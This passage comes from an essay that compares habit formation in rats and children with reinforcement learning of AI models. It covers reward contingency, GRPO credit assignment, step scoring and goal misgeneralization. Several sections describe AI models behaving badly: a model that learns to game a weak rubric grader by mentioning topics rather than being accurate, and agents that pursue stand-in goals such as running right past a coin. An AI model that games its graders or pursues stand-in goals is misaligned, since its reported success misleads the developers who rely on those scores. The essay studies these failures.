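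The same happens in mathematics when only the final answer counts. *PAPO* (2026) points out that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess receive the same advantage. Rigour still increases the expected reward if it makes the right answer more likely, but further care does not. Because the slope is then zero, updates on average neither strengthen nor weaken this extra care, so it may survive training or disappear for other reasons, such as a penalty on length. This last point is an inference from the update rule.

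### Graders that reward appearances

A reward can depend closely on an action and only loosely on what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a model with 7 billion weights, trained to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, another language model marked each answer against a checklist. Three stronger models that played no part in training marked the same answers. Every 25 updates, the researchers took the checklist items that the training grader had newly credited and counted how many all three stronger models rejected.

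With a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one of an item's two requirements. Graders also credited answers that only touched on the right topic. So mentioning more topics earned more reward, as pressing more does on a ratio schedule, and making the correct claim mattered less and less.

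Even after training with the stronger grader, judges who saw no checklist preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### Rewards that ignore the action

Researchers have tried the extreme case in the table, the coin toss. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised one mathematics model's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Other model families improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that the model had already seen in pretraining, and reports that random rewards brought little or unstable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems.

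Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) did find gains on newly generated problems, so prior exposure cannot be the whole explanation. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens and assigned rewards at random. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They suggest that a capable model already produces useful behaviour when the prompt calls for it, and that random rewards sometimes reinforce that behaviour by chance. This explanation is still disputed, but a reward with a slope of zero can clearly change a model substantially, even though its average push is zero.

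The most direct test of contingency is Schulz's experiment with pairs of identical models, in which one copy's rewards depended on its own answers and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Each play consisted of two choices between A and B, and all the copies had learned to answer B and then A. For the first copy, this sequence earned a reward 90% of the time and any other sequence 10% of the time. Either copy lost 0.2 if it started with B.

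The copies whose answers mattered kept giving the learned sequence in nearly every play, but their twins gave it in only 634 of 4,096. The twins received the same rewards but mostly switched to answering A twice, which avoided the cost. If a reward simply strengthened whatever preceded it, the twins would probably have kept their well-learned answer. So training with a policy gradient can remove an action when the reward no longer depends on it, though this result does not show that a model would adjust after its weights are fixed.

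In a second experiment, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, so both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. In one copy the rewards always followed the same sequence, and in the other they came at random. The first copy learned an unrelated task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average. Both experiments used small models and simple games. Schulz hypothesises that a noisy grader, whose rewards depend only partly on the answers, would also slow a model's later learning, but has not tested this.

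### Early actions and late scores

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so a tool call gains credit whenever the attempt ends correctly, whether or not the call helped, as *TACO* (2026) points out. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains a partial exception: when several attempts begin with the same tokens, their advantages combine, so those tokens get credit that reflects the results of all those attempts. Tokens after the attempts diverge still get credit only from their own attempt's result.

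In rats, a delay between the press and the pellet weakens goal-directed control. In GRPO, delay alone does not weaken the credit an action gets, since the first token gets as much as the last, even if the reward comes hours later. But the chance of later mistakes does weaken the link between an action and its reward. Suppose an attempt passes only if all ten stages of a task are right, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Getting the first stage right raises the chance of passing from 0 to 0.8⁹, or 13%, so the slope is 0.13. At the last stage, if the other nine are right, the slope is 1.

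These numbers are an illustration, but researchers have measured a related effect in training methods that use a critic, a network that predicts the final reward. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that a critic can predict rewards well overall and still become less reliable at ranking actions taken long before the final score.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes an agent that requests medical findings and then chooses an action. Its reward is the value of that action minus a penalty for each request. The reward doesn't show which request changed the decision, so an agent may choose an action after a single request if that works for common cases.

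### Scoring the steps

Developers can strengthen the link between actions and reward by scoring individual steps. *AdaVDR* (2026), which describes an agent that researches questions about videos, warns that such scoring can also credit needless steps, because a tool call may return useful evidence that the model could have recovered without it. Its method therefore weights each call by how necessary it was. This resembles ΔP, which is the probability of an outcome with an action minus its probability without the action.

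Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested step scoring on mathematics problems. They cut each attempt at five points and had the model finish it four times from each one. They used the share of correct endings to estimate how promising the attempt was at that point, and scored each segment by the change in this estimate. After equal numbers of updates, a model with 1.5 billion weights did 1.5 points better with step scores than with final scores alone. But the extra endings took 91% of the tokens generated. With equal tokens, the step-scored model scored 14.3 points lower, and with equal training time 7.8 points lower.

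The case for step scores is stronger on longer tasks, because models rarely succeed at them. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with a 5% pass rate fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups, and learns nothing from those groups. They built tasks from a hidden, complete solution, so a program could score progress after every turn without generating extra attempts. An attempt earned 1 for passing, plus up to 0.25 for progress. Before training, a model with 9 billion weights averaged 0.25 on a set of difficult computing and mathematics tasks. Training on final results alone left it at 0.25, while training with progress scores raised it to 0.29. The gain is small, and the share of tasks that the model fully solved in a single try rose only from 6% to 7%.

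Another variant rewarded the model on every turn for how complete its work was, instead of for the progress it had just made. The average score was again 0.29, but attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of space before the model submitted anything. A model could keep earning reward by continuing to work when it was nearly finished. Of these rewards, this one is the closest to a reward based on elapsed time, if turns are counted in place of seconds.

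## Do choice, variety and uncertain rewards keep practised behaviour goal-directed?

Besides the schedule of reward, an experimenter decides whether a rat has one lever or two, whether two levers earn the same food or different foods, and whether a light or sound signals that pressing will be rewarded. Several experiments suggest that these decisions can keep an action goal-directed through far more practice than Adams gave his rats, or make it insensitive to the value of its outcome after much less.

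### Two actions and two foods

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported early evidence in 1985 and 1988 that practised behaviour can stay goal-directed. Their rats learned two or more actions, each earning a different food, and practised them extensively. When the experimenters then devalued one food, the rats still cut back on the action that had earned it. Adams's overtrained rats, which had one lever and one food, had not cut back. The title of Colwill and Rescorla's 1988 paper states that the role of response–outcome associations increases throughout extended training, nearly the opposite of what Adams's result suggests.

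Adams had proposed that a rat at first remembers how the pellets taste and smell, but after hundreds of pellets remembers only that pressing brings something good. Illness makes a particular taste unpleasant, so it would have little effect on pressing once the rat no longer connected the lever with that taste.

Peter Holland used a similar idea in 2004 to explain why Colwill and Rescorla's rats differed. A rat that earns two foods has to keep telling them apart, but a rat that only ever earns one doesn't need to keep track of the food's details. Holland found that rats trained on two actions that earned the same food ignored devaluation after long training, as his explanation predicts. On this view, a rat that ignores devaluation may still be pressing because it expects something good, rather than from a pure stimulus–response association.

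If Holland is right, eating two foods should keep a rat's lever pressing goal-directed whether or not it can choose between them. Yutaka Kosaki and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 2010 with pellets and a sugar solution. Some rats had two levers at once, each of which earned a different food. Others had one lever that earned one of the foods, and received the other food free. All the rats trained for a long time and got similar amounts of both foods. After the researchers paired one food with illness, only the rats with two levers adjusted their pressing.

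Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, point out a gap in this argument. A rat may pay less attention to the flavour of free food than to that of food it has earned. In that case, the rats with one lever did not experience the two foods in the same way as the other group. A fairer comparison would let both groups earn both outcomes, but let only one group choose.

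### Choosing between two cartoons

Klossek and colleagues ran that comparison with 42 children aged three and four, at their nurseries. The children touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to watch 11-second video clips. A red and a green butterfly always appeared on opposite sides, and each produced clips from a different cartoon series. The team varied which colour, side and cartoon went together.

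Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial and could touch either. The other half saw one butterfly at a time, in a mixed order, and completed ten trials with each. In both groups, a clip played after a random number of touches between one and five. The team used a random number because, in an earlier study where one touch was always enough, many children gave up almost as soon as the clips stopped. The children who could choose earned an average of 10.1 clips of one cartoon and 9.5 of the other, so the two groups saw nearly the same amount of each.

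The screen then played the three clips of one cartoon five times, which takes about three and a half minutes and makes young children prefer the other cartoon. Finally, both butterflies appeared together for a minute, and touching them did nothing.

Children who had trained with a choice touched the butterfly for the fresh cartoon more than the one for the repeated cartoon, while children who had trained with one butterfly at a time touched both about equally. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, since one this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

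Vázquez-Millán and colleagues showed that weak devaluation can make adults look habitual, but here both groups watched the same repeated clips. The children without a choice might also have been confused by seeing the two butterflies together for the first time. Klossek and colleagues checked for this and found that both groups touched the butterfly for the fresh cartoon at about the same rate, 0.35 and 0.32 times a second. This makes confusion less likely, but the children without a choice may also have touched both butterflies equally out of curiosity, which would look the same as habit.

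The children also had little practice, only about ten clips per button. Klossek and colleagues accept that the children without a choice may have ignored the cartoon's value from the start. They may never have learned which butterfly produced which cartoon. Kenward and colleagues used a different procedure and found that even two-year-olds adjusted to a change in an outcome's value after training with one action at a time. The cartoon experiment is therefore good evidence that choice helps children connect an action with its outcome, but much weaker evidence that choice prevents habits from forming.

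### Why choosing might matter

Dickinson's explanation uses the two probabilities that define contingency, which are the probability of the outcome with the action and without it. To learn that touching the red butterfly produces a cartoon, a child needs to see what happens in both cases. A child who can choose between the red and green butterflies does, because touching the green one brings the other cartoon. When the red butterfly appears alone, the trial always ends with its cartoon, so the child never sees a trial with that butterfly end any other way.

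The same reasoning applies to rats on interval schedules. Suppose a rat spends alternate minutes at each of two levers and earns about one reward a minute at whichever one it is pressing. The minute-by-minute correlation between presses on the left lever and food from that lever is about 0.58, compared with about 0.01 for a rat that only varies its speed on a single lever, because switching levers adds variation that steady pressing on one lever lacks. If both levers earn the same pellets, though, the rat gets just as much food in the minutes it spends away from the left lever, and the correlation between left presses and pellets falls to about zero. Dickinson's theory can therefore explain Holland's result as well.

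In the brain-scanner study by Tricomi and colleagues, adults ignored devaluation after three days of practice even though they had more than one button. Klossek and colleagues argue that these adults had no real choice, because a picture showed them which button to press each time. But when de Wit and colleagues used almost the same task in two experiments, longer practice did not make people less sensitive to devaluation, so taking away the choice does not reliably produce habits in adults.

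A different explanation concerns the cost of thinking. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a model in which an animal keeps a quick, habitual estimate of each action's value and works out the true value only when this is worth the time:

deliberate if (expected gain from knowing the action's true value) > (average reward per second) × (seconds that deliberation takes)

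Learning an action's true value helps only if it could change the decision. Suppose each estimate is uncertain by a standard deviation of σ. If two actions look equally good, learning the true value of one raises the value of the chosen action by about 0.4σ on average. If the estimates are three standard deviations apart, the gain is only about 0.0004σ, because the new information will almost certainly not change the choice.

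In a simulation with one lever, the alternative to pressing was worth little, so the habitual system's value estimates for the two options moved apart. The simulated animal stopped deliberating after about 100 rewards. With two levers that earned equally attractive foods, the estimates never separated, and the animal was still deliberating after 240 rewards. This result depends on the habitual system forgetting old experience. Otherwise it would become so certain of its estimates that deliberation would stop being worthwhile.

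*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes a simulation in which choice keeps behaviour goal-directed by limiting how strong habits become. When practice is split between two responses, each habit reaches only about half strength, which is too weak to override the animal's preference between the foods.

Both simulations reproduce Kosaki and Dickinson's result, but their designers already knew that result, so the match is weak evidence. Holland's finding is a harder test. Two levers that earn the same food are equally good, so an animal that weighs the effort of thinking should keep deliberating, and should press less once the food is spoiled. Holland's rats did not press less, and Dickinson's explanation accounts for this better.

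### Levers that take turns

Hu and colleagues gave their rats two levers, but only one at a time. In the first experiment, a lever was available for five minutes, and after a minute of darkness the other might replace it. This resembles the training of the children who saw one butterfly at a time, so by Dickinson's explanation the rats should have ignored devaluation.

But only the rats that had earned many rewards at a high rate did so. In the second experiment, rats on the lean schedule adjusted even after about 700 rewards on each lever, more than the 500 that had made Adams's rats insensitive.

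The difference between rich and lean training in the first experiment is uncertain, because a direct test of whether devaluation affected the two groups differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, 12 rats per group).

Dickinson's theory has trouble explaining the lean rats. In Perez and Dickinson's version, an animal compares pressing with not pressing only if both fall within the same short stretch of memory, but in the second experiment a lean rat spent about 24 minutes with one lever before the session moved on. Hu and colleagues suggest that rats can combine memories from separate episodes in the same box. This would reconcile the theory with the result, but it would require a much longer memory than the theory now assumes.

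Alternating between levers may also have had no effect. Hu and colleagues did not train any rats on a single lever with a single food, so their experiments can't show that a second lever kept behaviour on the first goal-directed. Garr and colleagues had already found that rats with one lever on a lean schedule became goal-directed with extensive training. Hu and colleagues' rats on the lean schedule may have adjusted for the same reason, regardless of the second lever.

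Accounts also differ on whether the rats in Colwill and Rescorla's classic experiments could choose between actions during training. Klossek and colleagues say they could. Hu and colleagues say the rats learned their actions in separate sessions, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* likewise describes Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment as the only one of its kind that offered both actions together. If the sessions were separate, Colwill and Rescorla showed that several actions earning different foods can stay goal-directed through long training, but their experiments provide little evidence about the effect of choice.

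| Training | Two outcomes? | Both actions available at once? | Adjusted to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosaki and Dickinson, two levers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kosaki and Dickinson, one lever and free food | Yes | No | No |
| Klossek and colleagues, both butterflies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Klossek and colleagues, one butterfly at a time | Yes | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues, lean schedule, 235 or 700 rewards per lever | Yes | No | Yes |
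| Hu and colleagues, rich schedule, 235 rewards per lever | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, rich schedule, 700 rewards per lever | Yes | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues, one rich and one lean lever | No | No | Yes |

Every group that could choose freely adjusted. Results varied among the groups without a choice, and having two outcomes did not predict which of them adjusted. The rats in the last row earned the same pellets on both levers, about 935 in all, and still pressed less when the pellets were spoiled, which conflicts with Holland's result. Hu and colleagues think the different reward rates helped the rats distinguish the two levers, whereas Holland's two actions were rewarded at the same rate.

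Choice does not guarantee that behaviour stays goal-directed, either. In Bar Or and Klavir's study, mice had two levers with different rewards and stopped adjusting their behaviour after extensive practice.

### Signals that announce a reward

Everyday habits usually have a trigger, such as the sight of a light switch. A rat in an ordinary lever box has no such trigger, because the lever is always there. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus*, a lever that came and went seems to have acted as a trigger. Rats pressing it five times for sugar water soon kept pressing regardless of the reward's value, unlike rats with a permanent lever.

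Results were less clear for rats working for grain pellets. After filling up on pellets, they pressed less, even after 43 sessions. But they kept pressing when the team made pellets unpleasant through illness, and free pellets between trials did not reduce their pressing either. The rats had taken in far more calories from pellets than from sugar water before the satiety test, so they may have pressed less because they were full. The team concluded that pellet rats had probably formed habits too, but acknowledged that the free pellets may have weakened the contingency too little for a proper test.

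The rats with a moving lever also behaved more automatically. They pressed faster and more evenly, and after a few sessions they stopped checking the food tray halfway through the five presses. It is hard to say which part of the procedure caused this, because the lever's appearance signalled a chance to earn food, its withdrawal signalled the food itself, and a minute's wait separated the trials. The groups were also small, with only five rats each in one of the main comparisons.

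Rats with a second action available can also form habits if signals show which action will earn food. The same paper cites work by Faure and colleagues, in which rats had two actions that earned different foods, and signals showed which action would be rewarded. The rats developed habits after overtraining. Turner and Balleine saw apparent habits in rats with two levers and two signals, although both levers earned the same pellets. When a signal shows which lever will earn food, the rat has no choice to make, much like Tricomi's volunteers, who saw a picture showing which button to press.

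Signals for food might keep an animal pressing without any habit. A sound that has often come before food can by itself increase pressing for that food, even when the animal is full. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments on this effect and concludes that it survives weak or incomplete devaluation of the food but is substantially disrupted by strong, complete devaluation. The rats with the moving lever kept pressing after illness had made them largely refuse the food, so this explanation fits them poorly.

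### Signals that are sometimes wrong

The reliability of a signal for reward can affect whether practised behaviour becomes a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments from Bouton's laboratory that began with a failure to produce habits. Rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was playing. They trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions, and devaluation reduced their pressing in every case. The longest training included about 1,054 rewards, whereas about 360 were enough to produce a habit in the same laboratory when lever presses could earn rewards throughout the session.

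With an eight-minute tone, the habit did appear after extended training. Besides being longer, this tone always brought at least one pellet. Pellets became available at random intervals averaging 30 seconds, so about half of the 30-second tones had ended without one.

Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, then separated the two differences. They gave all the rats 30-second tones and the same total number of rewards. Every tone brought at least one pellet for some rats, but only half the tones did for others. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing only in the rats with the unreliable tone.

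Two later experiments by the laboratory found the same pattern with six-second tones and a much richer schedule. They made the tone unreliable in different ways. One gave rewarded tones as often as in the reliable group and added unrewarded tones between them. The other kept the tones equally spaced and left half of them unrewarded, which lengthened the wait between pellets.

Bouton explains this by attention. In a theory of learning by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, an animal attends to a signal as far as its consequences still surprise it. In its simplest form:

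attention on this trial = |reward on the last trial − reward expected on the last trial|

A rat pays less attention to a tone as it gets better at predicting whether food will follow. If a rewarded tone counts as 1 and an unrewarded tone as 0, a tone that always brings food raises the rat's expectation towards 1, and its attention falls towards zero. If the tone brings food half the time, the expectation settles near 0.5, so the rat is wrong by about 0.5 every time and keeps paying attention. Bouton extends this idea to actions, proposing that an animal also stops attending to what it is doing once the reward is predictable, and that an action performed without attention is a habit.

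That extension is the weakest part of the theory. Other experiments have found that rats and people keep orienting towards an unreliable signal, but in the habit experiments, researchers inferred attention to the press from the same result that attention is meant to explain. There was also an exception to the theory. When the laboratory used the arrival of the lever as the signal, rats developed habits even if only half the arrivals brought food. Bouton suggests that a moving lever is so noticeable that unrewarded trials weaken its effect less, but says the difference is not fully understood.

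Dickinson's theory explains these results less well. It can explain why 66 sessions did not produce a habit, because a rat that presses during the tone and stops afterwards keeps experiencing periods of pressing with food and periods without either. But unrewarded tones add periods in which the rat presses and gets no food. According to the theory, this should weaken the correlation between pressing and food and make habit more likely, yet the unrewarded tones made habit less likely.

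### Habits that surprise can undo

If habit depends on low attention, something unexpected should restore goal-directed control. Bouton's laboratory trained rats long enough that they would ignore devaluation, then switched some of them to a different food for a single session. Those rats pressed less when the team later devalued the original food. In another experiment, the team devalued the food first, then gave the rats unfamiliar pellets to eat for half an hour just before the test, which also made them press less. Giving rats free food in a different box, in sessions mixed in with the last training sessions, had a similar effect.

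Moving the rats to a box that looked, smelled and felt different also turned their habit into a goal-directed action. An action trained only briefly stayed goal-directed in both boxes. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses the animal's knowledge of the outcome without erasing it, and does so only in the situation where the habit formed. These results are hard to reconcile with Perez and Dickinson's theory, which assumes that habits erase this knowledge.

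Bouton also suggests this as a reason why de Wit and colleagues failed to find habits in people. Practice may have produced a habit that some surprising feature of the procedure switched off before the test. This is plausible but difficult to check, because it could explain any failure to find a habit.

### Not knowing whether and not knowing when

Uncertain reward seems to have opposite effects in different experiments. Thrailkill and colleagues kept rats goal-directed by making it uncertain whether a tone would bring food. DeRusso and colleagues found that uncertainty about when food would become available made mice more habitual.

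Lin, Nishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*, argue that attention explains both. When food becomes available exactly every 60 seconds, a rat does well by keeping track of time, which takes attention. When the interval is random, the rat has no regular timing to track and can press at a steady rate without paying attention.

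In one experiment, 36 rats trained on 60-second intervals for 14 sessions, and all of them still responded to devaluation afterwards. For another 14 sessions, a third of the rats heard a tone whenever a pellet was ready, a third heard tones unrelated to their own pellets, and a third heard none. Only the rats whose tone signalled a pellet stopped responding to devaluation. The tone made the timing of the reward easier to predict, and one explanation is that this freed the rats from keeping track of time.

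The evidence is suggestive at best. The team excluded two rats from the group with the useful tone as outliers, and a direct test for a change in that group's sensitivity between the first and second tests fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The result also fits a simpler explanation, that a reliable signal for when to press gives the rat a strong trigger, whether or not timing had required attention before.

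Random intervals loosen the link between a press and the next pellet, whereas an unreliable tone leaves the rat just as able to connect the two when food comes. Uncertainty about the signal may therefore protect goal-directed control, while a loose link between action and outcome weakens it.

### Which condition has the best support?

The best-supported finding is that unreliable signals keep practised behaviour goal-directed. Three experiments from Bouton's laboratory supported this by comparing reliable and unreliable tones with the number of rewards matched. In another laboratory, Turner and Balleine made one of two signals less reliable, and devaluation then reduced pressing under that signal only. The moving lever is the one clear exception. The finding applies only to actions that a signal sets off, and all of the subjects were rats.

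Free choice between actions with different outcomes has kept behaviour goal-directed in both rats and children, but only two experiments compared it with training in which subjects received both outcomes without a choice. Dickinson co-authored both, and only the one with rats involved long practice. The evidence for variety alone is weak, because Kosaki and Dickinson's rats that were trained with one lever and two foods still ignored devaluation.

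The two better-supported conditions may keep behaviour goal-directed for the same reason. When a signal is reliable, an animal can know in advance what to do and what will follow. An unreliable signal or a free choice between equally good foods leaves at least one of these uncertain each time. Experimenters could test this explanation by giving rats two levers that deliver different foods and varying how reliably a signal indicates which lever will work. If choice keeps an action goal-directed only while the rats are uncertain which lever will work, their lever pressing should become habitual as the signal becomes more reliable, even though both levers remain available.

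## Does the training of AI models include choice between outcomes?

In some experiments with rats and children, a free choice between actions with different outcomes kept behaviour goal-directed. A model makes choices throughout its training, since it draws every token from many possible ones, but nearly all of these choices are between ways of reaching the same result. It seldom chooses which result to pursue, because each task comes with its own criterion of success.

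### Many ways to reach one result

When a model makes eight attempts to repair the same bug, one might rewrite the faulty function, another change a single line, and another add a special case for the input that fails. GRPO compares the attempts and strengthens the approaches that pass. Because some attempts use an approach and others don't, the comparison includes both probabilities that define contingency, the probability of passing with the approach and the probability of passing without it. Dickinson attributes the results of children who saw one butterfly at a time to the lack of this comparison. In this respect, training a model resembles choice training.

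Every successful approach to a coding task ends in the same outcome, a program that passes its tests. The closest arrangement in animal experiments is two levers that earn the same pellets, and the evidence from it conflicts. Holland's rats ignored devaluation of the pellets after long training of this kind, but Hu and colleagues' rats still adjusted when one lever delivered pellets more often than the other.

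The range of means also depends on what the model could do beforehand, because GRPO can only strengthen approaches that turn up among the attempts. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of a model on different selections of worked solutions to generated puzzles, then gave the copies identical reinforcement learning. On the kinds of puzzle missing from the worked solutions, some of which appeared in the reinforcement learning, the copy trained on more varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more problems at least once in eight tries. This shows that varied means can improve skill, but the experiment did not test for habit because it did not change the value of a solution.

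When every outcome in training is equally good, people can do well without learning which outcome each action produces. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* points out this problem in a common habit test, in which volunteers learn which key to press for each picture of a fruit and a correct press earns another fruit. Because every fruit is worth points during training, volunteers only need to know which key goes with which picture. The paper's redesigned task avoids this by making only half of the outcomes valuable.

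Most AI training resembles the older task. A model earns reward by completing whatever task it is given, so it could score well with rules that link each kind of task to a way of working.

### When the same situation calls for different results

During training, a model works on one task per attempt, as some of the children saw one butterfly per trial, and it switches between kinds of task, as Hu and colleagues' rats switched between levers. But the children had two butterflies, while NVIDIA's reasoning specialist had 25,600 tasks. A prompt also usually describes the result the user wants, while nothing on a butterfly indicated which cartoon the children should aim for.

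The same situation can require different outcomes in training. A training set might pair one broken program with two requests, one to make it pass its tests and another to explain the bug without changing the code. A model that always repaired broken programs would fail the second request.

The size of this penalty depends on how often such requests occur. Suppose a share α of the tasks involving a broken program ask only for an explanation. A policy that always repairs the program perfectly earns an average reward of 1 − α. It loses half the reward if α is 0.5, 2% if α is 0.02, and nothing if every broken program comes with a request for repair. Even after training on thousands of tasks, a model can therefore ignore what the prompt asks for without losing reward, as long as each situation always comes with the same request.

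A model might follow requests without representing the result. It could have learned that the word "explain" calls for one kind of response and "repair" for another, just as Turner and Balleine's rats pressed the lever that matched the signal.

### The prompt as a cue for reward

In some experiments, a tone signals to a rat that pressing can now earn food. The prompt plays a similar role for a model, which is rewarded only for what it writes after a prompt. Mao and colleagues' experiment suggests that this cue can be strong, because training on random tokens improved performance in mathematics only when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a problem.

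*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. Each program inserts new details into a fixed template, so a model may never see the same problem twice, but it sees the same wording repeatedly, much as a rat hears the same tone repeatedly.

Thrailkill and colleagues found that rats stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones brought food and became habitual when every tone did. For a model that passes a kind of task with probability p, the prompt predicts reward with probability p. In the simple attention formula that Bouton draws on, attention equals the difference between the actual reward and the expected one. If the expectation has settled at p, this difference averages

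p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The average absolute advantage in GRPO is nearly the same quantity, 2p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G for a group of G attempts.

| Pass rate | Average surprise | Average size of advantage, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If a prompt always led to reward, a rat would therefore stop paying attention to it, on Bouton's account, and GRPO would stop changing a model's weights in response to it. These effects differ. Bouton proposes that the inattentive rat keeps acting from habit, but a model that has stopped learning from a task may still take the result into account when it acts.

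Developers often keep models from succeeding on nearly every prompt. Zeng and colleagues' software makes problems harder once the model solves 90% of those at the current highest level, for instance by giving it a longer list to sort.

However, an average pass rate of 50% doesn't mean that each result is uncertain. If a model always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half, each prompt predicts the result perfectly. The uncertainty also has a different source. After an unrewarded tone, the rat got no food whatever it did, whereas a model usually fails because its attempt was poor. A task without a solution, or a grader that rejects correct answers at random, would be more like the unreliable tone.

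### The agent that ran to the right

The best-known demonstration of what happens when two outcomes always coincide uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. The game was built to measure whether trained agents could handle new levels, and it can generate as many as researchers want.

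*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on 100,000 game levels for 200 million time steps, and they learned to reach the coin reliably. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The variety of training levels did not help, because the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them, so the reward could not favour getting the coin over reaching the end, or the reverse.

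When the team placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation reduced the failures further.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents also ran to the end of the level, and scored almost as well when the coin was invisible, so they were mostly hitting it by accident. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a simple program that kept moving or jumping right got it in 55.50%. Their own method constructed two candidate goals and asked a person which was correct. With that one answer and no further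 rewards from the game, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, but the method is proprietary, so the result is hard to check. Researchers still use the coin agent as a standard example of right answers for the wrong reasons, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

It is less clear whether running right was a habit. Langosco and colleagues describe it as competent pursuit of the wrong goal. They also made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent ran through it, past where the coin had always been, all 114 times it got there. This fits equally well with a goal of going as far right as possible and with a stimulus–response association between the look of the game and the button for moving right. Moving the coin changes what running right achieves, but not how much the outcome is worth to the agent. To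 distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could penalise reaching the end, in a way the agent could recognise, and see whether it still ran there.

Shah and colleagues came closer to such a test. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost reward at each wrong sphere, although it could observe its past rewards. In training, its partner had been reliable, so following the partner had also meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

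### How many exceptions are enough?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often training must separate the intended goal from a stand-in for it. In one game, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes for agents to learn to seek it. In another game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish 1% of the time. A game with keys and chests needed the goal and its stand-in to be separated about 10% of the time.

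The team also proved that the problem can arise whenever exceptions are rare enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the stand-in loses at most 1 unit of reward in each exceptional level, so its average loss is at most α, the share of such levels. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best possible score can therefore accept this one if α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows that failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

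Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which tend to be the exceptions. In the game with the cheese in the corner, this made 1% sufficient. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, its more flexible version had a poor estimate and did worse than ordinary training.

GRPO has a weak version of this remedy built in, because tasks the model has mastered drop out of the updates. Suppose 98% of the tasks are ordinary and the model passes them 99% of the time, while 2% are exceptions that it passes half the time. In groups of eight attempts at the same task, about 8% of the ordinary groups and 99% of the exceptional ones contain both passes and failures. Only these mixed groups change the weights, and about 21% of them come from exceptions. But if every attempt at an exception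 fails, that exception has no effect on the weights.

Agents that train on one goal at a time can still have consistent preferences when they later face a choice. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Most learned to seek one object and then, in a second stage, another. Only one goal was present at a time, much as the children in the single-action group saw one butterfly at a time. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and gave every object a score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

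The preferences depended on the order of training. Agents still valued the colour or shape of their earlier goal after learning a later one. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the later goal's new features. This resembles blocking in animals, in which an animal learns little about a new signal when a familiar one already predicts the food. These results come from small networks that learned only to navigate mazes, but they suggest that training on a single goal produces preferences that nobody chose, even when it doesn't produce a habit.

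### Do varied tasks help a disposition spread?

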